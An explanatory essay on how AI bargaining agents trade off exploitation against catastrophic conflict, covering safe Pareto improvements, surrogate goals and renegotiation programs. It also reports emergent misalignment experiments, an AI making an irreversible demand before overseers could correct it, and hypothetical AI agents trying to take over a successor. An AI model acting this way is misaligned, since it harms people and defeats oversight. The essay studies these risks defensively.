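Work aimed specifically at preventing conflict is useful only if capable AI systems would sometimes fail to avoid conflict without it, and if it achieves something that intent alignment alone would not. The second condition requires either that aligned systems could still fight wars their overseers would reject on reflection, or that we could make conflict less likely even among systems that had escaped human control.

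Clifton doubts that capable systems will always keep the peace, for the reasons given earlier. DiGiovanni was fairly optimistic in 2026. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because the AIs or their developers might rule out these improvements by mistake. If the 0.02% chance of conflict already allows for the likelihood that capable systems will find a peaceful solution, reducing it again because of this optimism would count the same likelihood twice.

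Alignment could fail to prevent a conflict for ordinary reasons. DiGiovanni imagines developers who take the seemingly sensible precaution of strictly prohibiting their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval, so the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal to protect what it valued from later threats. The developers could have avoided this with a narrow exception, if they had thought of it in advance. An aligned AI could also misjudge how much risk its overseers would accept, and make an irreversible demand before they could correct it.

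Alignment might make some kinds of suffering more likely. DiGiovanni describes a case in which OpenAI was training a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug caused it to produce as many of them as possible. Nobody was harmed, but a similar error in a powerful AI that was supposed to prevent suffering could make it create suffering instead. An AI with unrelated goals would be less likely to fail in this way. Better alignment would also give a cruel ruler a more obedient AI. Alignment work could still reduce suffering on balance, since an AI out of human control might be especially willing to start a conflict, but success at alignment wouldn't eliminate these risks.

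The Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons not to leave the whole problem to more capable successors, even though people with aligned AI assistants could presumably design cooperative systems better than we can. Alignment may fail before such assistants exist. If it succeeds, the first aligned systems will have to bargain with each other over the design of their successors, possibly in a hurry. These are strong reasons to find out which early decisions would be irreversible, but weaker reasons to try to solve all of bargaining theory now.

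### The turn to malicious traits

The Center on Long-Term Risk has moved away from treating conflict as almost the only route to deliberate suffering. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* described its main concern as suffering that advanced AI systems create deliberately during conflict. *Model Persona Research Agenda*, one of the Center's two agendas for 2026, also considers AIs that might want to cause suffering even without conflict. It concentrates on how traits such as spite, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models and how training could prevent them. The other agenda covers safe Pareto improvements, so bargaining remains about half of the programme.

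The reason for the change supports some of the objections above. The Center says that no path to catastrophe stands out as especially likely, so it prefers research that would be useful in many scenarios. Work on malicious traits fits that aim, because a spiteful AI is more dangerous both in and outside negotiations. An AI that tortured people for its own satisfaction would fit neither of the two dangers compared here, because it could do so even if no bargain had failed.

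Research on traits is also easier to test than research on future wars. In experiments that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its work, models trained only to write insecure computer code gave harmful advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, with such misaligned answers appearing in up to half of cases. One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction during training that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The model then shows much less of that behaviour when the instruction is absent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthropic has found that the method works against related problems in its own training. Nobody has shown that it would keep a much more powerful AI from becoming sadistic, but researchers can measure whether it works on current models.

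In 2025, the Center investigated whether training models on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss makes them spiteful in general. It has not published the results. Haggling over a price is close to such a game. If the effect is real, developers who train shopping agents to bargain harder could reduce exploitation while making the same models more dangerous in a serious dispute.

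### What extra work would change

A large danger doesn't deserve more work if the work would achieve nothing, or if others will do it anyway. The value of an extra project is the expected loss multiplied by the fraction of that loss that only that project would prevent.

Companies will probably fix exploitation that users notice, such as double payments, and some of the latest models already resist nearly every trick that researchers have tried. Markets are much less likely to correct overpayment that users can't see, and competition could add to the waste. If a buyer and a seller each spend $10 more on a better agent and the price they negotiate stays the same, both have lost $10. The public price comparisons suggested earlier would help, but providers with weak agents have little reason to publish them.

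The market also gives some protection against small conflicts. Customers will complain if their agents disable each other's accounts, and Anthropic's newer models were better at making peace. The market gives much less protection against catastrophic conflict, which is too rare to affect sales in a normal year and would mostly harm people who never bought the product. States have a strong interest in avoiding war, but a state that expects its agent to win concessions may not want it to be more cautious.

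Very few people work on the most specific remedies. In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk estimated that safe Pareto improvements had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time workers. One more person would increase that effort by 40%, but would increase a field of 1,000 people by only 0.1%. If progress depends on a field's percentage growth, the extra person would produce 400 times as much relative progress in the smaller field. This probably exaggerates the advantage, because diplomats, security researchers and game theorists also work on avoiding conflict under other names, and a field may be small because few people see a way to make progress in it.

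The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing only catastrophic conflict should be easier than also getting everything else about advanced AI right. But it acknowledges that progress on the general problem of alignment might be the quickest way to prevent conflict, and that influencing an AI after alignment has failed could be harder than preventing the failure.

Suppose a donor has $500,000 to spend. Funding public tests of shopping agents might reduce the $20 billion yearly loss from exploitation by 0.1%, which would save users $20 million a year. If a tenth of that is a gain to society rather than a transfer from sellers, the benefit is $2 million a year. Spending the money on preventing a conflict that would cause $100 trillion in damage would match this if it reduced the yearly chance of that conflict from 0.02% to 0.019998%.

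Nobody could ever measure such a change, or even check that it was in the right direction, though the bar looks very low. With the tests, the donor could see within a year whether they had changed what people paid. A donor who mainly wants reliable results should choose the tests. A donor who is willing to act on an argument, and thinks it shows at least the direction of the work's effect, has good reason to choose work on conflict. That reason is stronger if the conflict could involve vast suffering, but the comparison in money doesn't depend on this.

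Timing also favours some early work on conflict. If we postpone the tests of shopping agents for five years, users will lose money in the meantime, but the tests will still work. If during those five years an AI system irrevocably commits itself to fight, later research can't undo the commitment. The same urgency applies to the most extreme exploitation, in which an agent permanently signs away something its principal can't replace. A rule that agents may not make irreversible commitments without careful review would help with both, and a developer could adopt it without first deciding which danger is greater.

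## Setting an agent's bargaining policy when both dangers count

A principal has to choose how its agent will bargain before it knows whom the agent will meet. It can decide how much the agent demands, how the agent reacts to threats, what happens if demands clash, and when the agent must ask for approval. Most of these choices reduce one danger while increasing the other, but a few could make conflict less harmful without making the agent easier to exploit.

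### How much to demand

The demand game had only a soft policy and a hard one, but a real agent can choose something in between. Suppose the stake is worth 100, and 4% of counterparts have locked in a demand for 60, 6% have locked in a demand for 50, and the rest give way. An agent that demands 60 clashes with everyone who has locked in a demand. One that demands 50 clashes only with those who insist on 60, and one that demands 40 never clashes.

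| Agent's demand | Chance of a clash | Average result with no damage | With damage of 150 | With damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 54 | 39 | −46 |
| 50 | 4% | 48 | 42 | 8 |
| 40 | 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The best demand falls from 60 to 50 to 40 as the damage from conflict rises. Lower demands prevent conflict, but the principal gives something up in every deal, including the 90% in which the counterpart would have given way. This loss may also grow, because counterparts who learn that the agent settles for 40 have a reason to lock in 60, and later to try 70.

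Firm demands protect the agent from this, but they lead to a fight with anyone equally firm. A compromise is to refuse unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose a counterpart could have half of the stake but demands 70. If the agent refuses with probability r and a refusal does damage D to the counterpart, the greedy demand brings the counterpart 70(1 − r) − Dr on average. That is less than 50 if

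**r > 20 / (70 + D).**

If conflict causes no damage, the agent has to refuse greedy demands about 29% of the time to make them unprofitable. If conflict causes damage of 1,000, refusing 2% of the time is enough. Rare refusals can therefore deter exploitation when conflict is very destructive, as long as the counterpart knows the policy in advance and fears the damage. If the counterpart has already locked in its demand, refusing 2% of the time lowers the agent's average result from 30 to about 9, assuming the agent suffers the same damage.

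### Refusing all threats

Refusing every threat is the only simple policy that could remove both dangers, but it works only if threateners know about it and believe it before they commit to carrying out their threats.

The agent also has to recognise a threat. A supplier that says it will sell elsewhere unless the price rises may only be describing its best alternative, and an agent that refuses to respond could lose a good contract. Language models have made the opposite mistake. In early trials described in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends its campaign. Other models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat. All these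 models were of the GPT-4 generation or older, so current ones may do better.

An agent could go further and punish anyone who threatens it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, describes punishment as a *dual-use* ability. Social norms depend on it, but it also makes extortion possible.

### Demands that depend on the counterpart's

An agent that can inspect its counterpart can adjust its demand to that counterpart. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if the other side refuses. The program protects its principal from exploitation partly by exploiting counterparts that would give in.

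A gentler program might demand 60 but settle for 40 if the counterpart has already locked in 60. Like any agent that checks before it commits, this program gives its rival a reason to lock in a high demand first. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the agent may therefore prefer a demand it can't revoke.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how this can go wrong even when programs can read each other's code. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each principal has a favourite time, worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. A third time is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0. A rigid assistant always insists on its principal's favourite time. A flexible one holds out for the favourite too, but gives way if it sees that the other is rigid.

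A rigid assistant gets 3 against a flexible one and nothing against another rigid one. A flexible assistant gets 1 against a rigid one and nothing against another flexible one, because both hold out. A principal therefore does better to send a rigid assistant if the chance that the other is flexible exceeds one in four. If both principals believe that it does, both send rigid assistants and the meeting never happens.

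### Accepting several standards of fairness

Agents may also clash because their principals have different ideas of a fair deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a repeated game in which two players choose between two outcomes and get nothing if they choose differently. One outcome pays 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, while the other pays 2 to each. A reasonable person could defend the unequal outcome because it has the larger total, or the equal one because it is better for the worse-off player. They could also defend tossing a coin between the two, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average and so maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, as the Nash solution requires.

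Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. The paired agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they had learned different ones. In another game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents mistook a counterpart's attempt at a fairer split for cheating and punished it.

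The remedy they tested is a *norm-adaptive* policy, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. The agent starts with one standard from a list of those it accepts. If the counterpart seems to be following another, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only behaviour it identifies as real cheating. Two agents that both accept the same two standards and pick at random have an even chance of matching on each try, so they need two tries on average. In the repeated game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common.

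Accepting more outcomes makes agreement more likely, but it also gives a rigid counterpart more chances to get its way. If the first player accepts both outcomes and the second accepts only the equal one, the first player gets 2 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability.

Even so, a list of standards seems better than a general willingness to concede. The principal can work out in advance the worst deal any standard on the list would allow, and the agent can still resist a counterpart that demands everything. This protection is weaker if the counterpart can lie about what it values, because a false claim can make a fair-looking standard favour the liar. The experiments avoided this problem by giving each agent full knowledge of the other's payoffs.

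### Asking a human

Requiring human approval can prevent both an irreversible concession and a rash commitment to fight. It can also strengthen the agent's position, since a counterpart can't pressure an agent into signing something it has no authority to sign. But people in a hurry can also make bad commitments, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says they too might rule out better options by mistake.

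The principal also has to decide what the agent should do if nobody answers. If it concedes by default, a rival can time its demands for the middle of the night, when nobody is likely to answer. If it fights by default, a broken connection could start a war. A safer default is to neither sign nor escalate, though this won't help if the rival is already attacking.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The policies so far change what an agent demands or how often its demands clash with others', while safe Pareto improvements mostly change what happens after a clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers principals who send representatives to bargain for them and can't predict what the representatives will do. The principals look for new instructions that leave each of them at least as well off as the original ones would have, however the representatives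 would have bargained. "Safe" refers to this guarantee, which doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the odds.

For example, suppose two states would otherwise fight over a territory. They could instruct their representatives to draw lots for it, giving each side the same chance it would have had of winning a war. Each state is as likely to get the territory as before, but neither suffers the damage of war. The states need to agree on the odds, but not on a fair division of the territory. Single combat between champions is an old, imperfect precedent.

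Such improvements can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under certain assumptions the search is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast for every large game.

### An executed threat before and after a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal is one way to get a safe Pareto improvement. Baumann proposed giving an agent a "meaningless" extra goal to draw threats away from what its principal values. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob's business leaves the local market. Bob could tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way.

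The table gives invented payoffs, in thousands of dollars, for a larger version. Leaving the market would transfer 50 from Bob to Alice. The advertisements would cost Bob 200, and either threat would cost Alice 10. Bob's agent gives in 80% of the time, and Alice always follows through if it refuses.

| Outcome | Bob, threatened with advertisements | Bob, with a surrogate goal | Alice, in both cases |
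|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in (80%) | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Alice carries out the threat (20%) | −200 | 0 | −10 |
| Average | −80 | −40 | 38 |

The surrogate goal halves Bob's average loss, but only by making the threat harmless when Alice carries it out. It doesn't reduce exploitation, because Alice still gets her way in 80% of cases. A policy of never giving in would save Bob the remaining 40 if Alice believed it, but she would lose the 38 she expects to gain. She would therefore have a reason to doubt the policy, or to commit herself before he announced it. The surrogate goal doesn't reduce her expected gain, so she has no such reason to resist it.

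With these payoffs, Alice doesn't care which threat she makes, so Bob might have his agent respond in the same way if she threatened to burn slightly less. This also helps if she slightly doubts that the agent will give in to the surrogate threat. If she believed it gave in only 78% of the time, she would still prefer that threat if it required her to burn less than about $4,500. At 76% or less, she would have no reason to prefer it even if she had to burn nothing. In practice, Bob may not know how the two threats compare for her, a difficulty that Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* calls private information.

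Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 invented scenarios to test whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. Simply instructing the models worked badly. Fine-tuning them on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step method. A model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a fresh copy of the model responds to that version. The fresh copy isn't told about surrogate goals, because a model told that the threat was harmless might be less likely to give in.

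The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. These matter because an agent that spent its principal's money protecting other people's money would serve its principal poorly. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the method changed the models' choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the fine-tuned model.

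These experiments allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. They also didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch targets, which must happen for the method to protect anyone.

### Replacing a doomsday device with a smaller conflict

In the other worked example, from the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, two AI agents are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands 50% of the influence over those values, whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

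In the safer version, each agent submits a *renegotiation program*. If only one side has such a program, that side acts as it originally would have. If both do, they still demand 50% and 80%, but when the demands clash, each proposes that both try to take over without doomsday devices. The proposals match, so the agents carry them out.

Suppose full control is worth 100 and the device would leave each agent with −1,000. In the smaller conflict, each agent has an even chance of winning and suffers damage of 60, so its average result is −10. Each is 990 better off than with the device, although neither has reduced its demand. A takeover struggle between powerful AI systems could still be terrible for everyone else. If the agents trusted a simulation of the struggle, they could reduce the harm further by accepting its result instead of fighting.

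Both agents must be able to verify the programs and bind themselves to the outcome, but these abilities could also make their threats more credible.

### The temptation to demand more

Agents may demand more if they expect a clash to do less harm, just as people may take more risks if they have insurance. In the demand game's main illustration, a hard policy is worthwhile only up to a 2.8% chance of a clash when the damage is 1,000, but up to about 43% when the damage is 10. If A foresees that B will use the safer arrangement to bargain harder, A may refuse to join it.

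The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't join. If an agent would otherwise have demanded 50% but demands 60% from everybody because it expects most of them to join, it could meet the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

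A more direct solution is to improve the results of both yielding and clashing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) do this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* for a version of Chicken in which players can pay each other. The players agree to choose symbolic moves first, then act and pay according to the result.

| Symbolic result | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
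|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5. The extra value comes from an outcome worth 8 to one player and 0 to the other, which the second player would never choose without a payment. Under the agreement, the players choose that outcome and share the 8 unless both dare. If both dare, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of the original crash and a 7 in 12 chance of the result of both swerving.

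In the original game, daring is worthwhile if the chance that the other player dares is below one in six. The agreement leaves that threshold unchanged. If it had only raised the crash payoff to −2, the threshold would have risen to two in five, giving both players more reason to dare. The players can therefore make a clash less damaging without encouraging one, but they need some spare value to reward whoever yields.

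Many games have no such outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players could sometimes sell outsiders a financial contract whose payout depends on the symbolic result. In theory, this makes an improvement possible in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. States seem unlikely to sell such contracts on a war, but companies might do something similar through insurance.

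### Appearing aggressive

An agent may worry that joining a safe Pareto improvement will make it look as if it plans to bargain hard. A counterpart that sees only that the agent has limited its losses might commit to a high demand and refuse to join the improvement. The agent would then face a more dangerous clash than if it had never tried to join.

The renegotiation programs are a partial answer because, if a counterpart doesn't renegotiate, they treat it exactly as the original programs would. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by using such a program if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This assumption seems reasonable if counterparts read the whole program, because they can see that it is no more aggressive towards them than the original.

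The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents may avoid detailed information about each other because responding to it could make them exploitable. They might check only whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, since a counterpart would have to check the agent's goals rather than its response to every possible program. The Center hasn't established whether that would be enough.

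### Choosing among improvements

Agents that want to avoid the worst conflict may still disagree about how to do so. In the doomsday example, A might propose drawing lots with even odds while B insists on odds of 80 to 20. If neither gives way, B triggers the device after all. Safe Pareto improvements can thus recreate the disagreement they were supposed to make harmless.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that each agent name a set of outcomes it would accept and adjust that set in response to what the other side does. If the sets overlap, the agents choose from the overlap. They prove that each agent gets at least the payoff from its least favourite outcome on the Pareto frontier. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each principal, so the assistants could at least settle on the third time. In a dispute over dividing a fixed resource, the guaranteed payoff is roughly what an agent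 would get by conceding everything.

This guarantee is more useful than it may sound, because conceding everything is much better than a doomsday device. It also gives B little reason to hold out. If a failed negotiation never leaves B better off than A's complete surrender would have, B gains nothing by causing a failure.

The result depends on assumptions about how others respond, and it doesn't guarantee anything above the minimum. The Center also reports that the published procedure is flawed because it offers the fallback to counterparts unconditionally, which encourages them to renegotiate more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on good behaviour appears to fix this, but the Center hasn't confirmed that it does.

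### Losing the option early

A developer can rule out these methods before anybody needs them, as in the earlier case of an AI that couldn't change its values without human approval. The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that fixes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may inflate them because it doesn't yet care about the harmless threats. If it adopts the goal first, it cares about those threats when it decides what to demand.

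The easiest precaution is to keep later improvements possible. Besides reviewing irreversible commitments, a company could let its agent commit to a price but not to a fixed punishment for refusal. It could also include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in its models' training data. These measures don't require knowing now which improvement will work best. But they leave the agent less able to make irrevocable demands, and a more reckless rival might exploit that.

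Research may not be ready in time, either, because so few people work on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned a four-week course in August to find more researchers (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026).

### Policies for three kinds of agent

A shopping agent can be stubborn without much risk, and a safe Pareto improvement would only complicate its negotiations. It needs a good estimate of the market price, a spending limit and a willingness to walk away.

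For a corporate negotiator, failure might mean a lawsuit or a stopped production line. If the damage equals the stake, a hard policy is worthwhile in the main illustration only when the probability of a clash is below about 19%. A firm also deals with the same counterparts repeatedly, so it can benefit from a reputation for refusing threats. It could accept several standards of fairness and agree in advance to arbitration, which limits the damage without requiring either side to lower its demands.

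An agent that controls weapons or infrastructure should rarely, if ever, make a demand that it can't withdraw. Modest demands will sometimes let a rival take advantage, so the agent's principal should also protect the few things it could never recover, such as control of a port. States could agree on fallback procedures before a crisis, as long as each can check that the other has adopted them. Surrogate goals are less suitable for now, because nobody has shown that a hostile state would believe an agent has one. The absence of war is weak evidence that the policy is working, so the principal has to watch for smaller warning signs.

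The ratios in the table are rough judgements.

| Deployment | Damage-to-stake ratio | Dominant danger | Suitable policy | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Near 0 | Exploitation | Firm demands, comparison of sellers, a spending limit | Other agents get the same goods for less |
| Corporate negotiator | About 0.1 to 10 | Usually exploitation, but conflict in disputes that could stop production or end in court | Several acceptable standards of fairness, refusal of threats, arbitration agreed in advance, approval for permanent concessions | A shrinking share of the profit with repeat counterparts, or more stalled deals and lawsuits |
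| System controlling weapons or infrastructure | 10 to 1,000 or more | Conflict, along with irreversible concessions | Modest demands, no irrevocable commitments without review, verified fallback procedures | More near misses or automatic retaliation, or new threats after each concession |
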